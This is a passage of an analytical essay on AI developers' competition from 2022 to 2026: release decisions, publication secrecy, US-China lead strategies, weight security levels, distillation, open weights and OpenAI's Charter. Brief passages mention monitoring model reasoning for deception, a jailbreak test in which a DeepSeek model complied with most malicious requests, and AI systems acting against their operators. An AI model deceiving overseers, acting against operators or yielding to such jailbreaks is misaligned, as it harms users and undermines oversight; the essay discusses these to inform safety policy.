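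Others took the delay as evidence of good faith. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined such decisions in a 2023 report on costly signals, which are statements or actions that would harm the sender if it went back on its word. The report praised Anthropic for accepting a loss to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was then on OpenAI's board, and *The New York Times* reported that Altman complained to her about the comparison with Anthropic.

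Anthropic withheld its chatbot to avoid starting a race, but it described that decision publicly only in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT appeared. That was too late for its restraint to serve as a signal and persuade OpenAI to wait. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that rumours of the chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 and added to the pressure to release something first. If so, the chatbot helped to start a race even though Anthropic had not released it.

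### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a "low-key research preview". According to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the release. Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million signed up within five days.

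OpenAI had set the pace for the whole industry with ChatGPT without expecting to. The model behind ChatGPT was an improved relative of GPT-3, and Google had comparable technology. OpenAI's technical advantage was probably GPT-4, which it had finished training in August 2022 and was still testing in private, so outsiders could see only its lead in users.

Google changed course within weeks. Its management declared a "code red", according to *The New York Times*. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and to create a "green lane" to shorten safety reviews. According to a memo first reported by CNBC and cited in Fortune (2023), one of Google's AI teams was told to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. A spokesperson said Google was still testing its technology internally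 to make sure it was helpful and safe.

On February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. According to EncycloReader, Google first gave it to outside "trusted testers". It opened to the public in the United States and Britain in March. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. In April, Bloomberg reported that an executive had overruled members of her team who judged that Bard was not ready and might cause harm.

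That month an interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether Bard often made things up. He answered that this was expected, because "no one in the field has yet solved" the problem (quoted in Murray, 2023). Dean had cited the same problem in December as a reason for caution. Google had added a button that let users check an answer with an ordinary search, but it had not solved the problem and was now willing to accept more risk.

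In September 2022, DeepMind described its chatbot, Sparrow, in a paper but did not release it. On April 20, 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. Pichai said the merger would speed up Google's progress. The merger gave Hassabis more computing power and more control over Google's AI research, and made him responsible for the models that had to compete with OpenAI's.

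Hassabis told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, the technology would have stayed in the laboratory for longer. He said his company would have done more projects like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, and might have cured cancer. This fits the plan he described in 2022, before ChatGPT, of pausing to analyse systems as they approached AGI. He described that plan before OpenAI overtook his company and gave it a motive to say that it had chosen to wait.

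Two of Hassabis's colleagues have viewed the delay less favorably. In October 2025 Pichai credited OpenAI with moving first and said that Google's chatbot had still had too many problems to release. He thought that without ChatGPT, Google might have launched it a few months later. That December, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "messed up" by investing too little in the transformer and by being too scared to release chatbots that said silly things. If Pichai is right, ChatGPT shortened Google's preparation by only a few months. Hassabis apparently wanted to wait much longer, but Google probably would not have let him.

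### How publication closed

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, the same day that Anthropic released Claude. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) runs to about 100 pages and covers the model's test scores and risks in detail. It omits the model's size, the hardware and computing power used in training, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for the omissions. It said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

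Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was, for now, a more important reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4. The model had been hard to build, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in its early years. In 2016 he had defended openness as useful for recruitment and planned to end it as AGI approached. By 2023 OpenAI no longer needed to give away its research to attract staff, and it had a model that other companies wanted to copy.

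According to the report, OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how to launch GPT-4 without pushing others to rush. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would help. OpenAI had already spent about seven months testing and improving GPT-4, partly because of this concern, but it did not wait six more. Microsoft had been running a version of GPT-4 in Bing since February. At that launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

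Google was already restricting what its researchers published. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Dean had told his staff in February to share their discoveries only after Google had turned them into products. Until then, he had run his division much like a university, and it had published hundreds of papers in a few years. Dean told the staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading those papers. Hassabis had expressed a similar concern in an interview that TIME published in January 2023, complaining of "freeloaders" who read other laboratories' research and contributed none.

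The publication rules grew stricter after the merger. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One of its sources said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. Current and former staff said that Google had blocked a paper that made its Gemini models look bad beside GPT-4, and another that revealed a weakness in ChatGPT. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses, and cited its responsible disclosure policy.

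Keeping a training method secret denies it to all rivals, including careless ones, so safety may be part of the reason for an embargo. But safety is a poor reason to suppress an unflattering comparison. Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 that developers could keep their science and code secret while staying open about safety. If the staff's accounts are right, a company that starts reviewing research for commercial harm may also withhold some safety findings.

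OpenAI withheld another kind of information in September 2024. Its new model, o1, reasoned in writing before it answered, and OpenAI decided to show users only a summary of this reasoning. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the reasoning for signs of deception. It argued that such monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI should not train the reasoning to look acceptable. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things that a company would not want to show its customers.

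That is a good reason to hide the raw text from ordinary users, but hardly a reason to hide it from safety researchers. The commercial argument applies to everyone, because raw reasoning is very useful for distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that displayed its full reasoning. Within days Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, said that the company would show more than before, but that showing everything would help competitors distil its models. In February OpenAI began showing fuller summaries but kept the raw text hidden.

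### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

A developer that changes a policy as soon as a rival moves may still have adopted it for safety, because the rival's move sometimes removes the safety reason for it. Anthropic withheld Claude to avoid starting a race, and that reason no longer applied once ChatGPT had started one. It therefore helps to check whether each developer's stated safety reason still applied when it acted.

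| Policy | What a rival did | Did the safety reason still apply? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 | Copied it and built larger models | Less, because copies were available | Kept to its timetable |
| No published weights for GPT-3 | Published a model of similar size | Less, for the same reason | Kept the weights private |
| LaMDA kept largely internal | Released ChatGPT | Yes, false answers still misled people | Announced Bard within ten weeks |
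| Claude withheld | Released ChatGPT | No, the race had begun | Released Claude |
| o1's raw reasoning hidden | Showed its own model's reasoning | Yes, largely | Showed fuller summaries |

Google's policy on LaMDA is the hardest to justify. Google had objected to releasing the model because it invented facts, and ChatGPT's release did not fix that. Google could fairly defend releasing Bard on the grounds that people were now going to use unreliable chatbots anyway and that its own might be better than the others. But this does not justify shorter safety reviews, since a company that wants to offer the safer product has no reason to check it less.

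In July 2022, an international group of researchers made BLOOM, a model similar in size to GPT-3, available for download. This weakened the safety reason for withholding GPT-3's weights but didn't remove it, because BLOOM was less capable than the best versions of GPT-3. OpenAI kept withholding the weights, and it also made its money by selling access to the model. With GPT-2, OpenAI had no revenue to protect, and it published the full model's weights within nine months.

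Anthropic's decision in 2022 is the best evidence of a safety motive in this period because the company gave up a great deal of money by making it. Its publication policy is weaker evidence. Anthropic says it generally does not publish capabilities work because it does not want to speed up progress, but a company with no interest in safety would keep the same discoveries secret. The stated reason may well be sincere, but it is hard to test.

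In 2022 Anthropic held back a model because it was more capable than anything the public could use. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. Amodei now argued that a successful company with strict safety rules would push its competitors to adopt similar ones. Critics told Perrigo that building frontier models still added to the competitive pressure.

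### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to release nothing

Sutskever tried to escape this pressure. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built its only product, a safe superintelligence. The founders wrote that this would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure and let the company "scale in peace". Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would not have to take part in a "competitive rat race".

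A company with no customers has no launch dates to meet, loses no sales when it runs more tests, and spends nothing on serving users. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion and that its larger rivals used much of their computing power for products, so the gap in computing power for research was smaller than it looked.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) could not stop anyone else from building superintelligence first. Its founders promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so they were still in a race, but without selling products along the way. They depended on investors who would wait years for a return. Competitors could also hire away its staff. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company, and co-founder Daniel Gross left to join Meta. A laboratory that releases nothing also gives outsiders,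 including rivals who fear it, very little evidence of how far ahead it is or how careful it is being.

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said he still saw merit in going straight to superintelligence but might change the plan, both because building it might take a long time and because he had come to think it valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. He argued that people find it very hard to imagine such systems from essays, and that governments and companies will take the danger more seriously once they have used them. He expected AI companies to become much more "paranoid" about safety as their models grew stronger, and he expected fierce competitors to start working together on it.

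He also doubted that anyone could make a complex technology safe mainly by thinking about it in advance. Aircraft became safer because engineers studied crashes and corrected the faults. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports his view, since its staff had prepared for disinformation but encountered medical spam. The comparison is less reassuring for superintelligence, because engineers can learn from a failure only if they survive it.

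Sutskever added that SSI would release its system gradually even if it went straight to superintelligence, and that the open question was what to release first. If SSI starts with something weaker, it will get the evidence from real use that he now wants, and it will also have customers, competitors' products to match and launch dates to meet.

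## 2023 to 2026: Security and open weights with China as the expected rival

In 2023 American AI companies faced most of their competitive pressure from one another. But many people in the companies and in Washington thought China was the more important rival, because no American law could make a Chinese company slow down. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. By 2024 some writers had built a safety strategy on this rivalry. They argued that American developers should guard their secrets, stay well ahead of China, and use part of the lead to make their systems safe.

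### A lead long enough to spend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AGI by about 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion as AI systems took over AI research. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the 20-to-30-year technological lead the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought a lead of a few months might be decisive if progress were fast enough.

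Aschenbrenner wanted to use the same lead for safety. He expected new technical problems to appear during the intelligence explosion, and thought developers might then have to stop for six months or move much of their computing power to safety research. He called this "cashing in" part of the lead. He thought a country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety".

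A country can use its lead for both purposes only if the lead is long. If it is 24 months ahead and stops for six, it is still 18 months ahead, which Aschenbrenner would regard as decisive. If it is eight months ahead, the same pause leaves it two months ahead, and he expected a country in that position to race without any caution.

He dismissed an early treaty as fanciful because either side could gain too much by breaking it. In his plan, the United States would first make clear that it was going to win. It would then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

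Dario Amodei made a similar argument on ChinaTalk in early 2025, giving the example of using six months of a two-year lead to be careful. He thought America would have to speed up somewhat, but that restricting China's access to chips would lengthen America's lead without reducing the time for caution. He expected China to catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but thought the critical period would come by 2030.

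Amodei was less confident in the plan than Aschenbrenner and said it might be futile. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and that compelling evidence of a danger to every country could change both governments' minds. He told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their first task.

### What security would have to withstand

A lead lasts only as long as rivals cannot copy it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worried most about theft of the weights of an AI system that could do AI research, which would let China start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind. He also wanted companies to protect their research secrets, which he thought could soon be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. He expected American laboratories to leak key breakthroughs within 12 to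 24 months. He cited Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret as a precedent.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the rough size of each kind of attack.

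| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
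| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At level 3, a company gives few people access to the weights, makes them work through software that hinders copying, and has two independent layers of defence. Level 4 requires special hardware at the most critical points. It also requires four layers of defence, because state hackers may know of many unreported software flaws and have other abilities years ahead of public knowledge. The best-equipped countries can mount attacks of this kind more than 100 times a year. Level 5 requires eight layers, and the company must keep weights that are not serving customers on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably take government help. Some of the experts it consulted thought level 3 measures would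 stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority attack.

A company that expects China to steal its models needs at least level 4 security. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. Anthropic's policy ties stronger security to more dangerous models, but no company's policy can make level 5 feasible.

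Research secrets are harder to guard than weights, because an employee can reveal a secret in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The experts they consulted worried most about spies recruiting staff and employees talking carelessly. At the highest levels of security, a company would have to restrict its researchers' travel and communications, which would slow their work.

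Aschenbrenner accepted that tighter security would slow research, but argued that progress at 90% of full speed is better than having everything stolen. He recognised that a company that slowed down alone might lose to its American competitors, so all of them would have to do it. Over two years, a 10% slowdown would delay progress by about 2.4 months, a small part of a two-year lead. But a country only three months ahead would lose its whole lead in two and a half years, unless better security also slowed the follower by stopping it from copying.

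### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

In 2024, *Situational Awareness* rated the best Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. It noted that one of them, Yi-Large, seemed to have reached GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4's release. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Investors feared that advanced AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

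Amodei thought the news about DeepSeek had been misunderstood. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, he explained that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's costs fitted that trend. Companies were still spending about ten times more each year because better models were worth more. He was worried that a Chinese company had matched the engineering of the leading American companies for the first time. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips, and that it would need many more to stay near the frontier.

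R1 was evidence that the leader in reasoning was only months ahead, and that a follower could move quickly once the leader had shown what was possible. It was weaker evidence that the gap in useful work was small. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable tasks. By August 2026, they thought the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

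### Chip controls and limits on distillation

R1 led Amodei to call for tighter chip controls, including a ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. The H20 was poor for training models but good for running them, which mattered more now that models reasoned at length before answering. The US government began requiring licences for H20 sales in April 2025 but promised in July to grant them. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

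Amodei had wanted the opposite. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, also counts looser chip controls as a departure from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. It finds his predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics.

Developers could restrict access to their own models without waiting for the government. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said that virtually all of China's leading laboratories were distilling American models. He said Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" that helped them (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

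Chhabra put the American lead at 6 to 9 months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation. If so, distillation had halved the lead, and a leader that paused for six months would stay only 0 to 3 months ahead, rather than 6 to 12. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, since the accused laboratories sell cheaper competing models. Nobody can observe how far China would have progressed without distillation.

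### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) set out two possible outcomes of the competition. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, China is only a few months behind and makes up for it by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

Anthropic expected policy to decide between them. It wanted the government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and punish distillation. Prosecutors had charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models in South-East Asia on chips that China could not import. American law allowed this because it covered chip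 sales but not remote access. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The safety argument in *2028* is that a close race pushes companies to release models with less testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. When a US government centre used a common trick to get around safeguards, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. This is good evidence that DeepSeek had weaker protection against misuse, but it does not show how a Chinese company would behave with a long lead and more time.

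The paper is much less specific about how to use a lead than about how to gain one. Anthropic says that a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and would make safety talks with China more productive, but it does not propose giving up any particular part of the 12 to 24 months for safety. If the lead is still growing in 2028, nobody has begun to use it that way. Amodei's six months were a clearer commitment, although he offered them only as an example.

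### Open weights at Meta and OpenAI

Meta was the main American company to release its models' weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024. Meta did not sell access to models, so it lost little revenue by giving them away. It also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed technology, as it had depended on Apple's phones. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends Zuckerberg's essay as one of the clearest accounts of Meta's reasons.

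Giving models away was a good strategy for a follower like Meta, because it made it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge for theirs and let outside programmers improve the software around Meta's. Zuckerberg agreed with Aschenbrenner that spies could easily steal models from American companies, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that closing the models would not keep them from China and would mostly hurt smaller American companies and universities. Four months later, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's earlier models for military use. Within days, Meta opened its models to US national security agencies.

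Amodei told ChinaTalk that companies that start by releasing open weights often stop when they need to make a profit. Meta's policy soon changed in roughly this way. Llama 4, the open-weight model it released in April 2025, disappointed users, and Meta spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory to build superintelligence. In July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. He also told investors that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, saying it hoped to open future versions.

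Both of Zuckerberg's reasons may have been sincere. But weak security and China's access, which he had discussed in 2024, were at least as much of a problem for a stronger model. The larger change was that Meta now hoped to lead and had more to lose by sharing.

OpenAI moved towards openness. Eleven days after R1's release, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he said not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman said he wanted the world to build on open technology from the United States that reflected democratic values.

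Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. These versions were still less capable than its closed model o3, and they added little to what people could already do with other companies' open weights. OpenAI could therefore publish the model without giving away its lead. But how much a model adds depends on what rivals have already released. As Chinese companies publish stronger models, a more dangerous American model can pass the same test.

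### The gap in December 2026

By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, which made it easy to confuse the gap between open and closed models with the gap between China and the United States. For example, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate as a comparison between Chinese and American models. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models closed. If so, measurements based on open-weight models overstate how far China is behind. Unreleased American models cause the same measurements to understate it.

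*中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an assessment published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, compares Chinese and American models by task. It finds that Chinese models match or nearly match American ones in Chinese conversation and among models small enough to run on a personal computer. On long programming jobs with many files and tools, it finds that Chinese models lose track of information or make mistakes more often, and the author expects them to need one to two years to catch up.

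| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model and the closed frontier, on a general index | 93 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Open-weight models and the frontier, on hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Chhabra, quoted by Seth, July 2026 | Chinese and American models, on average | 6 to 9 months |
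| Huxiu, June 2026 | Chinese and American models, on long programming jobs | 1 to 2 years to catch up |

The estimates measure different things. Raschka counts how long ago closed models reached a score, while Huxiu's author predicts how long China will need to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was written. Once both leader and follower score close to 100%, for example, a test can't be used to measure any remaining lead. The estimates for current models come close to Amodei's two years only on the hardest tasks.

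Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made its weights public in November. According to The Next Web, the company removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot gave up some capability for safety even though it was behind, which is evidence against the view that Chinese followers never do so. But anyone who downloaded the weights still got a model much better at hacking than the previous one, and can train the removed material back in.

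Amazon released Ergo in December as an American alternative to such models. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's programming test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. By Raschka's count on December 3, Ergo was 84 days further behind the leading closed models than Kimi. Ergo may keep some customers from building on Chinese technology, but it adds little to what Chinese developers can already download.

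### Objections to relying on a lead

Some writers doubt that America can gain a lead this long. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes China as an aggressive "fast follower", usually months behind at a fraction of the cost, and calls a lasting, decisive American advantage unlikely. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's expectation of AGI by 2027. If AGI takes much longer, China may have time to build its own advanced chips.

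Others think the companies are measuring the wrong kind of lead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that using AI widely and safely in factories, transport and public services matters more than having slightly better models, and that China may be years ahead in deployment and public trust. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the frontier models America has bet on could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Anthropic partly agrees, since *2028* lists domestic use and global sales as separate fronts of the competition, but it considers the models' intelligence the most important. That is plausible if AI will soon do most AI research, but less so if several countries continue to offer models of similar quality.

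*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the race it claims to describe. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that governments in the twentieth century failed to remove threats to all humanity because they treated them as matters of national defence. Aschenbrenner would probably reply that China will notice AI's importance anyway, from the industry's revenue and from data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Beijing did not need an American essay to see the value of AI, but it may learn from such essays that the United States intends to use AI to dominate China.

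In the 2013 race model, a leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, so chip controls that widen the lead add less safety if they also increase China's enmity. Suppose they double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but raise China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The safety level then rises only from 0.4 to 0.5, and if enmity reaches 1, the safety level is no higher than before the controls. A government that feared permanent defeat might also try to sabotage the leader.

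Scott Alexander accepts the goal of staying ahead of China but denies that safety rules endanger it. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he estimates that tests for dangerous abilities cost about $25 million, compared with tens of billions for training a frontier model. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for possible later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With these costs, an American model that would have been ten times the size of China's best could be 9.8 times its size.

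Alexander thinks that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years over China. At that rate, losing 2% of the computing power would shorten the lead by three to six days. He cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about twofold, which would shrink the lead to about four to seven months. He finds it strange that some opponents of safety rules support those sales. Some safety rules also protect the lead. For example, a Californian law requires developers to report how they guard their unreleased weights.

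His estimate is persuasive for the modest rules he considers. It does not cover the six-month stop that Aschenbrenner and Amodei had in mind, which would use up a quarter to a half of his one- to two-year lead. The measured gaps are also smaller than a tenfold advantage should produce on his scale. Smuggling and distillation may have narrowed them, or computing power may add less to the lead than he thinks.

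### How China has responded

Chinese developers have mostly agreed that limited access to chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He added that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company saying that access to American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Anthropic suggests that officials and state media are trying to influence American policy when they call the controls futile. Yet in 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests that the government was willing to lose some computing power to reduce its dependence on America.

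Chinese accounts of distillation differ. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which Chinese laboratories rely. When DeepSeek published its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it denied having trained the model by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages that may include output from those models. Huxiu attributes the American lead largely to users, because companies with more customers doing complex work have more real tasks to learn from. If that is right, closing accounts would slow China less than Chhabra suggests.

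Open weights have been China's most effective commercial response. Huxiu cites a Hugging Face report that Chinese open models accounted for about 41% of the world's downloads over a year. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, much the same concern that OpenAI's founders had raised about Google in 2015. Li proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. This would also have helped a follower get access to what the leaders were restricting.

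### Whether copying makes the leader's care pointless

Theft would undo only some of a leader's safety work. A thief with the weights could remove the safeguards that stop customers from building weapons. Training that makes a system less likely to act against its operators would still affect the stolen copy, although the thief might weaken that effect by retraining it. The risk of theft gives the leader even more reason to do this training well, because a stolen copy would be outside its control.

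A theft would also erase the lead time that the leader had planned to use. With a tenth of the computing power, China could run fewer copies of a stolen AI model that does research, and might fall behind again. But Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that China could build power stations faster than America and would probably be less cautious. Before stopping for six months, a leader therefore has to know how far ahead it is and whether anyone has already broken in.

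Distillation is more limited, because a rival must be able to query a model to copy it. Rivals therefore cannot distill a model that the leader uses only internally, and copying the public version does not by itself let them surpass that version. They also cannot distill a new model while the leader is holding back its release for testing.

Open-weight releases by followers limit what the leader's caution can achieve, even if nobody steals or distils the leader's models. Anthropic can refuse to help hackers, but its refusals make less difference once hackers can download a similarly capable model. The delay before then is still useful if defenders act in the meantime. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Browsers update themselves within days,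 but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year could still be exposed when an equally capable open model is released.

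## 2018 to 2026: Written commitments that depend on who is ahead

Developers have explained their strategies mostly in essays, emails and interviews, and could change them without telling anyone. Some have also published competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises that apply only if a rival gets ahead or takes more or fewer precautions than they do. OpenAI made an early one in 2018. Since 2023, others have appeared in safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

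### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it was worried that the last stage of building AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be that the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

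The 2013 race model, in which a leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, illustrates how much this promise could reduce risk. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.3 ahead of the next developer, and both followers have an enmity of 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If OpenAI drops out, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%, even before OpenAI contributes any staff or computing power. If the next developer is instead 0.12 behind the leader, OpenAI's withdrawal raises the safety level only from 0.2 to 0.24.

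OpenAI left itself a lot of room to refuse to help a rival. It decides which projects share its values and how near they are to AGI, and the two-year trigger is only an example. In the same Charter, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge, arguing that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A company that wants to lead will be slow to decide that a rival qualifies for its help.

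In March 2026 critics argued that the Charter's trigger had already been met and that OpenAI should stop competing. They were right only if one particular rival was ahead of OpenAI, was careful, and had a better-than-even chance of building AGI by about March 2028. Anthropic was the obvious candidate. The forecast is the weakest part of the argument, because even someone who expects AGI by 2028 may not give any single company a better-than-even chance of building it. OpenAI could also reply that its withdrawal would not have ended the race because several developers were close together, although the Charter makes no exception for that situation.

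### Whether the Charter still binds OpenAI

The promise does not appear in the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do this while still competing, and a rival's progress would not oblige it to start. Euronews (2026) compared the principles with the Charter and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not explain the omission, although he promised in the principles to be open about when, how and why they change. He also did not say that they replaced the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June.

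OpenAI also has obligations to two American states. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for concessions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Delaware's wording is stronger. According to the state's announcement (Delaware News, 2025), the company's commitment to its mission includes using the Charter's principles.

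Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, concluded that the promise had survived. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the group also pointed out that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, and that it would have to be there to be legally binding.

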